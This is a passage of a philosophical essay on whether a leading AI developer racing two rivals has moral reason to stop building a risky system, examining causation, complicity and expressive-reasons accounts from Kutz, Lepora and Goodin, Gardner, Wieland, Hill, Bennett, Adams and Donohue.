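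This result depends on which possibilities we count as relevant. If we hold fixed what B and C will in fact do, every remaining possibility contains a dangerous system, so A's stopping brings a safe world no closer and A loses this reason to stop. Gunnemyr and Touborg accept this, and suggest that people's intuitions waver because people switch between the narrower and the wider set of possibilities. They defend the wider set on the principle that if people end up with a bad outcome they could have avoided by acting differently, at least one of them must have failed to do what she had reason to do. Otherwise the lake would have died even though nobody had failed in this way.

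A defender of premise (2) can reply that the boat owners acted wrongly as a group but that none of them did so individually. The principle also implies only that *somebody* had a reason to act differently. The boat owners are all in the same position, so if one of them had a reason, they all did. But the developers are in different positions because A is in the lead, so a defender of the principle would need a further argument to show that A has such a reason.

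The reason this account gives A is also odd. As a rule of thumb, Gunnemyr and Touborg hold fixed everything that isn't somebody's choice. Suppose B handed its project over to software that nobody could switch off. B's finishing would no longer be anyone's choice, so there would be no relevant possibility without a dangerous system, and A would lose its reason to stop. That makes sense if the reason is about cooperating with others who could cooperate too, but much less sense if it concerns the people A's system might kill, who have just as much to lose whether a board or a program is running B.

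### From shoppers to developers

Katz is mainly interested in consumers. In one of his examples, Carla is thinking of buying a dress that she knows child slaves made. The chain that stocks it sells a million such dresses a year and would drop them only if sales fell below ten thousand, so her purchase will make no difference. Katz argues that she would still contribute causally to the chain's wrongdoing, as each stranger contributes to Chen's death, and that this gives her a moral reason not to buy the dress. The reason is weak because the contribution is tiny. Katz allows that a mother on a low income might do nothing wrong by buying the dress for her daughter's first day at school if a dress from an ethical shop cost three times as much.

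A, by contrast, builds the whole system. Katz discusses a proposal by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin to discount the wrongness of aiding a wrong according to how little the act contributes. Carla would get an enormous discount, while A would get none if the same scale applied to it. If Carla has a weak reason not to buy a dress, it seems that A must have a very strong reason not to build.

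The comparison is not fully secure, because the cases differ in more than the size of the contribution. Katz explains how a customer can be implicated in someone else's wrong, whereas A would create the danger itself. And in Katz's example of a large contribution, nobody else is ready to replace the contributor. Bahani works in the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to a man who is obviously about to go on a stabbing spree. His sale makes a difference, because the man would find it much harder to get a knife if Bahani refused. To resemble A's case, the example would need a second shop next door whose owner would gladly sell the man the same knife. Even then, Bahani seems to have a reason to refuse. But someone who accepts premise (2) will deny this, even though they already know that Bahani's knife would be a cause of the stabbings.

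### Blame afterwards and reasons beforehand

The NESS test is designed to identify causes after the fact, such as which fires burned down the cabin. A's directors still have to decide whether to build, and it isn't obvious why they should care about being a cause if the same thing will happen anyway. Being a cause might settle who is to blame for a harm without giving anyone a reason to act differently.

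The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) objects to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's argument that citizens should vote because each vote for the winner contributes causally to the victory. In its example, a demon will destroy the world unless at least fifty people vote against doing so, but he will torture one puppy for every vote against. You can see that fifty people have already voted against. You clearly shouldn't add another vote, which would get another puppy tortured and save nobody. Yet on Goldman's view, your vote would contribute to saving the world. The post argues that if this contribution had any appreciable value, it would outweigh the suffering of one puppy, so it must have almost none.

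It doesn't help to say that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. Suppose instead that fifty votes *in favour* are enough to destroy the world, fifty people have already voted that way, and each further vote in favour spares a puppy. Voting in favour still seems fine.

In both versions, however, the voter arrives after others have done everything necessary, whereas nobody has built anything yet when A makes its decision. A closer comparison is a demon who will destroy the world as soon as anyone presses a button. You are first in the queue, and the man behind you will press it a moment later if you don't. The demon offers to spare one puppy if you are the one who presses it. Many people who would cast the fifty-first vote would hesitate here, because whoever presses the button kills everybody. A defender of premise (2) has to say that you should press it, and that without the puppy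 you would have no moral reason not to. They might add that we hesitate only out of habit, since in real life we can never be so sure what the man behind us will do. That may explain some of the reluctance, but it's hard to believe it explains all of it.

Blame is also hard to separate from reasons, because a company with no moral reason to stop does nothing blameworthy by carrying on. We might blame the directors for their motives, for example because they would have gone ahead even without a rival, but then we are not blaming them for what they did. So anyone who agrees that A would be to blame for building must accept that A had a reason not to build. The alternative is to excuse both A and the hired killer, which is consistent but hard to accept.

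None of this shows how strong A's reason is. The reason is agent-relative, meaning it concerns what A itself does and not only what happens in the world. The people at risk are no safer if A acts on it. If A could save some of them by building, they might prefer that it did build.

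## Complicity as taking part in a wrong

If A finishes first and a catastrophe follows, A caused it. B and C contributed at most indirectly, by making A hurry. Still, many people would say that all three companies are involved in something wrong, whichever finishes first. Such involvement is complicity, a blameworthy connection to a wrong committed mainly by another agent or a group. Lawyers call the main wrongdoer the *principal* and the other party the *accomplice*. If an agent can be complicit in a wrong without affecting whether it happens, premise (2) may overlook a reason for each company to leave the race.

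### Intending to do one's part

About eight thousand Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would have burned even if any one of them had not taken part, so no single airman made a difference. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) nevertheless describes all of them as implicated in the firestorm. On his account, an agent is complicit because he has a *participatory intention*, meaning that he intends to do his part in a joint act that is wrong or harmful.

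An individual holds the intention, but he intends something that several people do together. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese, the picnic they are planning explains both purchases. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* quotes Kutz's principle that "I am accountable for the harm or wrong we do together", whatever difference I make to it. Each airman is therefore accountable for the harm they did together, even if none of them can say that he did it himself.

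In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) later applied the idea to lawyers in the American government who wrote memoranda after the attacks of September 2001 to justify the abusive interrogation of prisoners. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have taken place even if the lawyers had refused to approve them, but he still considers the lawyers complicit. He takes the same view of someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. Even if the burglar never uses the spare tools, Kutz thinks the giver is complicit because the tools might have been needed.

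People can describe their own intentions favourably, which is a problem for an account of complicity based on intentions. Kutz imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory is developing a technology for the Defense Department that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her daily work makes sense only as part of the department's project. Pauer-Studer objects that this reply relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her job is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution she works for.

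### Contributing to someone else's wrong

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin approach complicity through the problems of aid workers, who may have to supply a warlord to feed the people he controls. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal. Involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is already over, is less than complicity.

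The accomplice must know, or be in a position to know, that she is contributing to a wrong, but she need not want it to happen. How much blame she deserves depends on several factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists as follows.

| Factor | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the principal's wrong is |
| Responsibility | Whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that the act she contributed to was wrong |
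| Contribution | How central and how essential her help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether she could have reversed it, when she gave it, whether she helped to make the plan, and how readily she went along with it |
| Shared purpose | How far her aims overlapped with the principal's |

Lepora and Goodin combine the factors in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

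A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but his responsibility is zero, so both terms are zero and he deserves no blame. An accomplice who shares none of the robbers' aims still gets a positive score from the first term. The second term is harder to defend because it leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose seems to add as much blame as sharing a poisoner's. The formula also can't replace the definition of complicity, because someone who wants a wrong to happen but contributes nothing would get a positive score too.

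Being complicit doesn't imply that one should have acted differently. According to a review, Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* treats an accomplice as someone who has "a case to answer". Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews, and Lepora and Goodin think complicity like his can be the best available course. His contribution still counts against what he did, even though the lives he saved count for much more.

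### Getting someone to act for you

Saba Bazargan-Forward offers a simpler explanation, that most accomplices are responsible because they helped cause the wrong. In his example, a woman with a grudge against a bank sees a police car approaching during a robbery and distracts the officers. The robbers never learn of her help. He argues that she is liable because of what she caused, and that we need no special theory of complicity to explain why.

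Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, reserves the notion of complicity for people who did not cause the wrong but authorised somebody to act for them. He describes a villain who asks the underworld for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds of people give, and the villain receives far more than the assassin charges, so one donor's money may never be spent. That donor is still complicit in the murder, because by giving money for a stated purpose he accepted the villain's promise to pursue it, and so made the villain his agent.

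In a case with less at stake, a disabled man asks a woman to clean his front yard as a favour, and she agrees. Later she drives past his yard without realising it is his, stops to clean it because it is so unsightly, and carelessly ruins the orchids next door. His request had no influence on what she did. Bazargan-Forward holds that he must still help make good the damage, because she did what he had asked her to do. The authorisation can be weaker or stronger, depending on how the parties see their relationship, how firm their agreement is and how much is at stake.

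### The arms dealer's excuse

Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a simple courageous man refuses to take part in the lie. The lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, "but not through me". Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, finds this puzzling, because if the lie will come whatever I do, it is hard to see how it could come *through* me. Gardner's answer is that a wrong comes through me only if I contribute to it causally. An accomplice contributes by way of a principal. If you pay a hitman to kill your enemy, you are one of the causes of the killing, but only the hitman is the killer.

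Help that the principal did not need is a problem for this view. Suppose a burglar uses tools you lent him but would have got in without them. Gardner compares you to an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer may be right about the number of weapons sold, but Gardner denies that he may simply subtract the deals his competitors would have made from his own. He must justify his own deals, and he can appeal to the ones he prevented only if he went into the business to prevent them, which he obviously did not.

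Someone who accepts premise (2) will reply that a contribution that changes nothing needs no justification. Gardner assumes that it does need one, so his argument won't persuade them. But it does explain why the arms dealer's excuse sounds so weak to everyone else. The dealer is citing a fact that played no part in his decision to sell weapons, except perhaps by making him feel better about it.

Gardner and Kutz disagree about whether someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is complicit if the burglar never uses it. Gardner would call this a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. They agree that the supplier is complicit if the burglar used the tools but could have done without them.

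### Joining in when the harm is certain

A reason not to take part could be weaker in some cases than in others, whether or not complicity requires a causal contribution. Wieland develops this idea with three parties in 2020, before a covid vaccine existed. You are healthy and have little to fear for yourself. At Harmful Party, the crowd is already so large that the virus will certainly spread and the hospitals will be overwhelmed. At Risky Party, nobody knows yet whether too many people will come. At Harmless Party, most people have stayed at home and the rest can easily keep their distance.

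If you could make things worse only by causing an outbreak that would not otherwise happen, you would have no reason to avoid Harmful Party, where others have already made an outbreak certain. Nefsky's account gives you no reason either, because you can no longer help to prevent the outbreak. Wieland thinks your reason to stay away is strongest at Harmful Party, because by going you would knowingly join a group that is certain to do harm, and you would show indifference to its victims. On this view, you have a weaker reason to avoid Risky Party and none to avoid Harmless Party.

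Wieland argues for these degrees by considering a party that everyone else has skipped. Suppose the organisers have left a stack of face masks at the empty venue, and you could collect them for people who need them. The good you could do with the masks would easily outweigh any reason to stay away merely because a crowd *would* have been dangerous. But if the reason not to join were equally strong at every party, it would be just as easy to outweigh at Harmful Party. Wieland wants a reason that is strong at Harmful Party and absent at the empty venue, so its strength has to vary with the likelihood of harm.

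Lepora and Goodin's scale can support the opposite conclusion, because it gives more weight to more central contributions, and a contribution is less central the less likely it is to make a difference. Wieland accepts that centrality matters to some extent. But he points out that if nothing else mattered, a person who was certain to make no difference would have at most a very weak reason not to join in, however much harm the group did.

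Applying any of these accounts to A, B and C requires knowing which wrong they are supposedly taking part in. It could be the catastrophe, the race that leads up to it, or a single company's reckless decision to build.

### Taking part in the catastrophe

Suppose A finishes first and its system causes the catastrophe. A is then the principal, and B and C are the possible accomplices. They aren't complicit on Kutz's account, because they meant to finish before A, and nobody who is trying to defeat a project intends to do his part in it. Nor are they complicit on Bazargan-Forward's account, since B never asked A to build anything on its behalf. His account fits A's investors much better, because someone who invests in A for the stated purpose of building the system resembles the donor to the assassination fund, even if A raised more than it needed.

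B and C may be complicit on both Lepora and Goodin's account and Gardner's. If pressure from B led A to cut its testing short, and B knew that it would, B knowingly contributed to what A did. B's share of the blame would probably be modest, because it shared no purpose with A and was many causal steps removed from the catastrophe. But if A would have gone just as fast without rivals, neither account makes B and C complicit.

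B stands ready in case A fails, but that does not make B complicit in the way a back-up assassin is. Lepora and Goodin require only a *potential* contribution. They count the back-up as complicit even if the first assassin succeeds, because the murder could have taken a course in which the back-up fired the fatal shot. However, the two assassins are carrying out one plan to commit one murder, whereas B has its own plan. If A failed and B's system caused a catastrophe, B would be the principal in that catastrophe, not an accomplice in A's.

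A can also be an accomplice if B is the one that finishes. B may have used methods that A published, or trained its model on the outputs of A's model. If A knew that B would use these to build a dangerous system, A contributed to B's wrong. On Lepora and Goodin's account and on Gardner's, A therefore has a reason not to help B, and in particular not to sell its chips to B when it leaves the race. This is a reason against that way of stopping and against releasing models that rivals can copy, but A could respect it and still go on building in secret.

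Gardner's account seems to let A stop without becoming B's accomplice, at least while the two systems are equally dangerous. Gardner allows that failing to prevent another person's wrong can sometimes make someone an accomplice, and by finishing first, A could have kept B from bringing the danger into the world. A might therefore seem guilty whether it stops or continues. But Gardner lets people justify themselves before he classifies them as accomplices, and A can say that it could have stopped B only by running the same 10% risk itself.

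### Taking part in the race

The race itself might be the wrong, as a practice that makes every developer hurry with something none of them should rush. If so, A, B and C could all be complicit in the same wrong, whoever finishes.

Kutz's account would then require each company to intend to do its part in a race. Athletes do intend this. Two sprinters want to race each other as well as win, and either would lose the contest he trained for if his only rival didn't turn up. Developers don't seem to want the contest. If they are in an assurance game, each would prefer that nobody raced. If Karnofsky is right about them, each would be delighted to have no rivals. Either way, B doesn't intend that the three of them race together, just as two people running for the last seat on a bus aren't running together.

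The developers may still do some things together. If A, B and C agreed to lobby against a law that would have slowed them all down, they would share a project in Kutz's sense. Each would be accountable for what the others did as part of the campaign, including any misleading testimony B gave. That gives A a reason to stay out of the campaign, but not to stop building AI.

Wieland discusses a looser condition that Kutz applies to harms that involve no shared project. Under this condition, an agent can be complicit by participating in a way of life that causes the harm. A way of life consists of independent activities against a background of shared values. Frontier developers probably qualify, since they draw on the same research and many of their staff share the hope of building very powerful AI. All three would then have a reason to stop, but so might everyone who teaches machine learning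 or pays for a chatbot. The condition also covers the developers only by dropping the intention that explained why the airmen were implicated in the firestorm, which was what made Kutz's account distinctive.

One could also treat the industry as the principal and each company as its accomplice. Gardner sees the appeal of this in the case of the arms trade. The trade would exist without any one dealer but is necessary for every deal, so a dealer who makes no difference can still seem guilty as part of a guilty trade. Gardner objects to treating the wrong as something that exists anyway and only then asking how an individual can avoid being tainted by it, because the trade's wrongdoing consists of what the people in it do. He doesn't deny that a group can be a principal. In the AI industry, though, A, B and C have no means of making decisions together, so it is unclear who the principal would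 be.

Wieland's account requires only that each member of the group adds to whatever does the damage, even if they share no aim. If competitive pressure makes the first system dangerous, this would include all three developers, because each adds to the pressure on the other two, and each would then have a reason to stop. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the race is more like Risky Party than Harmful Party. But Wieland is willing to weigh the gravity of a harm as well as its likelihood, and few harms are as grave as a catastrophe of this kind.

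If the danger comes from the system itself rather than from haste, Wieland's account gives much less support for abstaining, because B's unfinished system adds nothing to the danger of A's. In a variant of Wieland's case, a man pays people to push a boulder towards a town, but plans to send them away and move it himself if too few turn up. Wieland says that his principle doesn't settle whether there is a reason not to push in that case, although there would be one if the man joined the others in pushing. A developer that would take over if A stopped is like the man who would move the boulder himself, so Wieland's principle leaves the replacement case open too.

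### The developer's own reckless act

A may do wrong without being part of a group that does wrong. If it is reckless to release a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe, A does wrong by releasing it, with or without accomplices. A is then the principal, and the release is wrong even if no catastrophe follows.

An account of complicity has little to add about A here. Lepora and Goodin's factors measure contributions to *someone else's* wrong, and Bazargan-Forward sees no need to appeal to complicity when the agent itself caused the harm. Kutz would call A the exclusive author of its release. Gardner's discussion of the arms dealer still applies because it is about a principal. A must justify its own release and can't offset it against the one B would otherwise have made. A could appeal to B only if it built its system in order to keep B from building one. Even if that was A's sincere aim,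 it would have exchanged one 10% risk for another, so the appeal wouldn't have much force unless B's system would have been worse.

B and C have the same reason not to release dangerous systems of their own, and it doesn't depend on what A does. They may also be accomplices in A's release if they knowingly made A rush it. In that case, they have contributed to a wrong as well as to the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe will probably never occur, but A commits the wrong by releasing the system.

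A defender of premise (2) can reply that recklessness is wrong only because it adds risk, and that A adds none if B would have imposed the same risk four months later. If that were right, the first person in the queue could permissibly press the demon's button. The reply is no more convincing if the button has only a 10% chance of destroying the world.

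## What taking part expresses

Even if a defender of the no-difference argument is unmoved by objections about causes and accomplices, the argument still depends on premise (3), that nothing else counts against building. The attitude an act expresses could count against doing it.

Suppose a man at a dinner tells a cruel story about an absent colleague, and everyone else laughs. If you laughed too, the story would be no crueller, and the colleague would never hear of it. You would still have a reason not to laugh, because laughing would mean siding with the man. This is an expressive reason, one that comes from the attitude an act expresses and not from what the act causes. If A has an expressive reason to leave the race, premise (3) is false even if the other two premises are true.

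### Siding with a wrong

*Moral Complicity* (2003), a doctoral dissertation at Rice University, explains complicity entirely in terms of expression. On this account, a person is complicit in someone else's wrong if her conduct aligns her with it by expressing a favourable desire, attitude or belief about it. Congratulating a swindler would be enough, even after he has taken the money.

The dissertation explains this kind of expression using William Alston's theory of illocutionary acts, which are the things people do in saying something, such as promising or warning. According to Alston, a speaker performs such an act by taking responsibility for certain things being so. If you promise to water a neighbour's plants, you take responsibility for intending to do it, and you have still promised even if you don't intend to. In the same way, someone can express approval of a swindle without feeling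 any.

The dissertation argues that helping with a wrong can itself express a favourable attitude towards it. Suppose you hold the ladder for a burglar who could have climbed the wall without one, so your help makes no difference. Kutz would call you complicit because you meant to do your part, and Lepora and Goodin because your help might have mattered. On the expressive account, you are complicit because you endorse the burglary by holding the ladder.

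The dissertation applies the account to the bombing of Dresden, which was also Kutz's example, and to doctors who refer patients for physician-assisted suicide. The referrals are a harder test because it is less clear what they express. A doctor who refuses to help a patient die may still tell him who will, and this could express approval of assisted suicide or only respect for his right to ask someone else. If assisted suicide is wrong, her complicity seems to depend on which she expresses.

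According to the dissertation, complicity is wrong because it expresses antipathy and disregard for the moral law. This explanation leaves out the victim. If you cheer on a mugger, the woman he is robbing can complain that you showed contempt for her, and it would be odd of her to complain on behalf of a law. The account would lose nothing by treating the wrong as disregard for her instead.

It is less clear what a developer expresses by building. Nobody at A, B or C favours a catastrophe, and building a system with a 10% chance of causing one doesn't suggest otherwise. The account applies more easily if the wrong is the recklessness of the race. By racing alongside B, A treats B's conduct as something a responsible company might do, which amounts to a favourable belief about it. *Moral Complicity* compares its account with others, including the one in Judith Kissell's dissertation, *A Comprehensive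 View of Complicity as Positive Collaboration and Toleration-of-Evil* (1997). As its title indicates, the dissertation extends complicity to tolerating an evil, so its account might cover a company that merely puts up with what its rivals do.

### Acting as though a wrong were permissible

In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue (2024) bases complicity on a duty to take reasonable care that our conduct doesn't give other people false moral beliefs or confirm the ones they already have. In Donohue's main example, Betsy drives the getaway car for a bank robber. By driving, she acts as though robbing the bank were permissible, whether or not she believes it is. Even if she is only trying to keep the robber from getting hurt, her intention does not settle what her driving expresses.

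People can fail in this duty by doing nothing. Benedict sits on the board of a corporation that he knows is doing something seriously wrong, and he doesn't tell the other directors, the regulators or the press. He may not intend to take part, and speaking up might have changed nothing, so accounts based on intention or causation have trouble explaining why he seems complicit. Donohue argues that Benedict is complicit because his position gave him a duty to object and he didn't.

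Silence doesn't always make people complicit. Donohue thinks that failing to march against an injustice can express the view that it isn't bad enough to march about, but grants that nobody can march every day. Donohue leaves open the question of when staying at home expresses anything. That question is easier to answer for A than for most people, because A knows more about the danger than the public does and is helping to create it.

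### Dissociating oneself from a wrong

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Hill (1991) asks why anyone should protest an injustice when protest will do no good. In one of his examples, a car factory has switched to making tanks for an unjust war. A worker knows that the factory will easily replace him if he resigns. If he protests, he will lose his job, and he expects nobody to listen because he belongs to a despised minority.

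Hill thinks that a worker who quietly went on building tanks would seem complicit, and that in general it is no defence that someone else would have helped. But the worker could avoid complicity by resigning without giving a reason, so the duty not to be complicit doesn't explain why he might protest. Hill also considers whether people might protest to relieve their feelings, or to punish those responsible by disturbing their comfort. He finds neither explanation satisfying, because relieving one's feelings is not especially admirable and the worst offenders care least about a protester's opinion.

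He suggests instead that protesters may be trying to dissociate themselves from evil. Who a person is morally depends partly on which people and causes she associates herself with, and this sometimes depends on the gestures she is willing to make. How much we admire such a gesture depends on how serious the wrong is, how likely reform is, how much good she could do by staying, and her motives.

In *Desert and Dissociation*, Bennett (2023) tries to explain why failing to dissociate oneself from wrongdoing can amount to complicity. He describes a man who takes a job as a close aide to a powerful person he knows to be a sexual predator. The aide needs the job, so he laughs at his employer's jokes and behaves as if nothing were wrong. He feels compromised, and Bennett thinks this is quite reasonable. Bennett argues that serious wrongdoing calls for a response that marks it as wrong, much as a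 favour calls for thanks. He thinks the fitting response is to withdraw some of the usual respect and goodwill for a time, rather than to do nothing, reward the wrongdoer, hurt him or banish him for good. Someone who carries on as normal fails to mark the wrong, and so remains associated with it.

If B is doing wrong, A has a reason to keep its distance from B, but that alone is not a reason to stop building. A could turn down a joint venture with B, or leave a trade association that B belongs to, and still finish first. But it is hard to see how A could mark B's conduct as wrong while doing the same thing. If the aide were a predator too, refusing to laugh at his employer's jokes would do little to distance him from his employer.

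### Feeling, meaning and audience

An act can express an attitude in several senses, which are easy to confuse. *Symbolic Value* (Adams 1997) discusses an act that expressed an attitude in one sense but not in another. On 17 June 1940, the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who had publicly opposed the Nazis, was sitting with a friend in a German café when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to his astonished friend to do the same, because they would have to run risks for very different things. He was turning from public protest to secret resistance, and the Nazis later executed him for his part in a conspiracy to kill Hitler.

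Bonhoeffer felt no loyalty to Hitler, but by convention the salute expressed loyalty whatever the person giving it felt, and the people at the next table presumably took him for a supporter. An act's conventional meaning can also differ from how onlookers interpret it. If he had raised his arm to call a waiter, someone might have mistaken it for a salute.

Adams admires Bonhoeffer but would like his life story better without the Nazi salute. In his view, a large part of being good is being *for* good things and *against* bad ones, and people do this mainly by saying so or through symbolic acts. Refusing to salute would have been a way of being against Nazism even if it had achieved nothing.

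Adams thinks acts of this kind get their meaning from convention, and he contrasts them with natural signs. An owner who leaves a light on in an empty house may convince a burglar that someone is at home, but she hasn't lied, because she hasn't testified to anything. Bennett relies less on convention. He thinks some acts suit an attitude, as kneeling suits humility because it makes a person low. He also distinguishes behaviour that a feeling causes from behaviour that captures an attitude, the way music can sound hopeful whatever its composer felt.

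The table applies the three senses to A. In each row, A's leaders know about the 10% risk.

| What A does | What its leaders may feel | What the conduct means by convention | What people may take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and says why | Alarm, or relief at having an excuse to quit | A public refusal | A matter of conscience, or a cover for failure |
| Stops in silence | Alarm, boredom or fear of bankruptcy | Nothing definite | Probably that the project was losing money |
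| Keeps building and warns the public | Alarm, ambition or both | The warning condemns what the building treats as acceptable | Sincere concern, or an advertisement for the system's power |

### Three things A could do

The accounts agree about a developer that stops and explains why. It no longer acts as though the race were acceptable, and it has dissociated itself from the race in words that people can understand. Adams uses the word "martyrdom" for standing up for something and suffering a loss that is due in some way to other people's opposition. A developer that gave up the lead against its investors' wishes would come close to this, and it would at least clearly have lost something by opposing the race.

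If A stops in silence, it is like Hill's worker when he resigns without giving a reason. It no longer expresses anything favourable about the race, so *Moral Complicity* seems to give no grounds for calling it complicit from then on. But dropping a product is not a conventional way of condemning it, and companies drop products all the time. People may draw the wrong conclusion from A's idle data centre, as they may from the light in the empty house.

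Donohue's duty of care may therefore require A to say more. If Benedict had resigned from the board and told nobody what he knew, he might not have done enough. If A's tests revealed a danger that B's engineers haven't noticed, A's silence could strengthen their belief that nothing is wrong. A may have good reason to withhold details that would help somebody build a weapon, but it could still say that it stopped because of the danger. Adams also points out that someone who hides her opposition for long enough may begin to doubt that it is real. The same could happen to directors who spend years calling their decision a change of strategy.

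The hardest case to judge is the developer that keeps building while it warns the public. Donohue imagines that Betsy spends the whole drive to the bank explaining why robbing banks is wrong. Donohue still thinks she is complicit but accepts that others disagree, and even counts the disagreement in the account's favour, since it is just as unclear whether Betsy has done her duty. This is too generous, because any account that gives no clear verdict on a hard case will match our uncertainty about the case without explaining that uncertainty.

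In a more helpful example from Donohue, a candidate says she cares about income inequality but regularly votes to cut taxes for the wealthy, and we judge her position by her votes. According to Donohue, people who do what they shouldn't express the view that it is permissible *for them, in the circumstances*. On this reading, A's warning and conduct don't contradict each other. Together they express the view that such systems are dangerous but that a company in a race may build them. A's leaders may sincerely believe this, but B could adopt the same view word for word, so A has done little to dissociate itself from B.

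A would be making a weak comparison if it likened itself to Bonhoeffer, who conformed outwardly so that he could resist. His salute was a cover for his resistance, whereas A's system is the thing A is warning people about. The comparison would be stronger if building the system helped to prevent the catastrophe, as the lesser-evil argument claims, but in the invented case it doesn't.

### Clean hands

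Hill reports that some people see symbolic protest as foolish and suspect the protester of merely wanting to be, or appear, morally pure. A company that gave up the lead to feel better about itself, while the danger stayed the same, might seem to deserve the same criticism.

Some protesters are certainly self-righteous, but that concerns their motives. A man who visits his sick aunt because he likes to think of himself as a devoted nephew may still have a good reason to visit her. A's directors could likewise be vain about a decision they had good reason to make.

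Adams grants that it would be selfish to always put what one's life expresses before the consequences for others. But he argues that other people also have an interest in what a person's actions express. If people regarded one another merely as obstacles and tools, they would care only about the effects of what others do. People who want to live together as partners and friends also care what the others are for and against.

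The eight billion people exposed to A's system would no doubt care more about surviving than about A's sympathy, but if premise (1) is true, A cannot improve their chances. It can still decide whether to treat their lives as something it may risk for a product, and they could reasonably care about that even if they knew B would do the same four months later.

### Whether the act must already be wrong

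If A may build, then building expresses only A's true belief that it may, and there seems to be nothing wrong with expressing that. So it seems we must show that building is wrong before we can say it expresses anything bad. In that case, what building expresses gives A no additional reason not to build.

Donohue deals with a similar worry about Betsy. It would be circular to say that her driving treats robbery as permissible because it makes her complicit, since her complicity is what we are trying to explain. Donohue instead considers what could count as a reason for her to drive. If her passenger were going to the airport to meet his daughter, the fact that she would be helping him would be a reason to drive. If he is going to rob a bank, that fact could be a reason only if the robbery were permissible. By driving to help him, she therefore acts as though the robbery were permissible.

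This works because we already know that robbery is wrong, and we don't need to know in advance that driving is. Likewise, there is nothing wrong with raising an arm, and the salute in the café was objectionable only because it expressed loyalty to something evil. So an act can express a bad attitude without already being wrong, but only if the attitude is about something bad.

In A's case, that could be the race as a whole. Someone who accepts the no-difference argument about each developer can still agree that it is bad for three companies to expose everyone to a 10% risk when all three could have stopped. By building, A acts as though this were acceptable. A's leaders may reply that they regard the race as unavoidable, and that they no more favour it than someone carrying an umbrella favours rain. But A is one of the three companies that make up the race, whereas the person with the umbrella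 isn't part of the rain.

The reply is limited because an expressive reason depends on a prior judgement about the race. If a race at a 10% risk were justified, perhaps because the system would save enough lives, A would express nothing bad by taking part. People who disagree about whether the race is wrong will also disagree about what A expresses by joining it.

### One act, opposite readings

Some people took Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace as a sincere warning, and others took it as a commercial retreat. If even a public appeal is this ambiguous, a developer can hardly be sure what stopping will express. The problem is common in politics. Liberman's *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!* quotes a defender of Confederate memorials who claims that most Americans associate them with Southern pride, not racism, and a writer who denies that voting for a candidate expresses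 all of one's moral convictions.

We don't usually treat every misreading of an act as part of what it expresses. If an act expressed whatever its audience took from it, A's stopping would express conscience to one newspaper reader and failure to the next, and A would seem to have a reason to stop only as far as the first reader was concerned. In Donohue's comparison, people aren't responsible for every accident in their driveway. They should clear the ice, but they needn't plan for a visitor who chooses to walk backwards.

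A's actions can rule out some cynical readings of its decision to stop. If A stops while it is in the lead and its sales are growing, a commercial retreat is a poor explanation. The same decision by C, which is well behind, would deserve more suspicion. A could also refuse to sell its unfinished system, since a company that cared only about its losses would want the money.

Some doubt will remain however careful A is, and that counts against relying heavily on expressive reasons. But it doesn't obviously favour building, because staying in the race also sends an unclear message. Some people will see a reluctant company that wants the technology in safe hands, and others will see a company that will risk anybody's life for a profit.

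### Messages that reach nobody

Perhaps the only reason to send a message is that somebody might act on it. If A's stopping persuades B's engineers or a few legislators, it changes something and premise (1) is false. If it persuades nobody, the message seems pointless. Either way, A seems to have no separate expressive reason to stop.

Donohue argues that people sometimes have a duty to object even when they know it will make no difference. One argument is that we should often treat other people as agents who might respond to reasons, and not simply predict that they will behave badly. Another is that some duties hold even if fulfilling them does no good, such as a duty to keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who writes about the duty to object to false or harmful claims, also thinks this duty holds whether or not anyone is likely to be convinced.

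The argument about treating people as agents doesn't help if premise (1) is true. It requires A to leave open the possibility that B will listen, but if B might listen, A already has an ordinary reason to speak. The comparison with promises is more relevant, but someone who judges acts only by their effects will say the same about pointless promises. Donohue admits to offering little argument here for people who don't share the intuition.

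Bennett's examples of mourning and thanking provide better support. Suppose an old man dies with no family, and a neighbour who barely knew him goes to his burial because she thinks his death deserves some acknowledgement. Nobody sees her there, and the old man can't know she came. She may feel better afterwards, but that isn't why she went, and she wouldn't have thought a pill with the same effect could replace going. Anyone who thinks she had a reason to go has accepted that an expressive act can have a point apart from its effects.

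A defender of premise (3) can say that the neighbour was just following a useful habit, since communities are kinder when people attend funerals. That may explain why the habit exists, but it is a less convincing account of whether she had a reason to go that afternoon.

### How much an expressive reason can weigh

Someone may grant that A has an expressive reason to stop and still think it far too weak to matter when lives are at stake. Adams largely agrees. He thinks it would have been irresponsible for Bonhoeffer to refuse the Nazi salute if pretending to be a Nazi had given him a unique opportunity to ensure the regime's overthrow. But if there was no realistic hope of successful resistance, refusing might have been the best way left to be against Nazism. Adams suspects the real situation was somewhere in between, though closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe.

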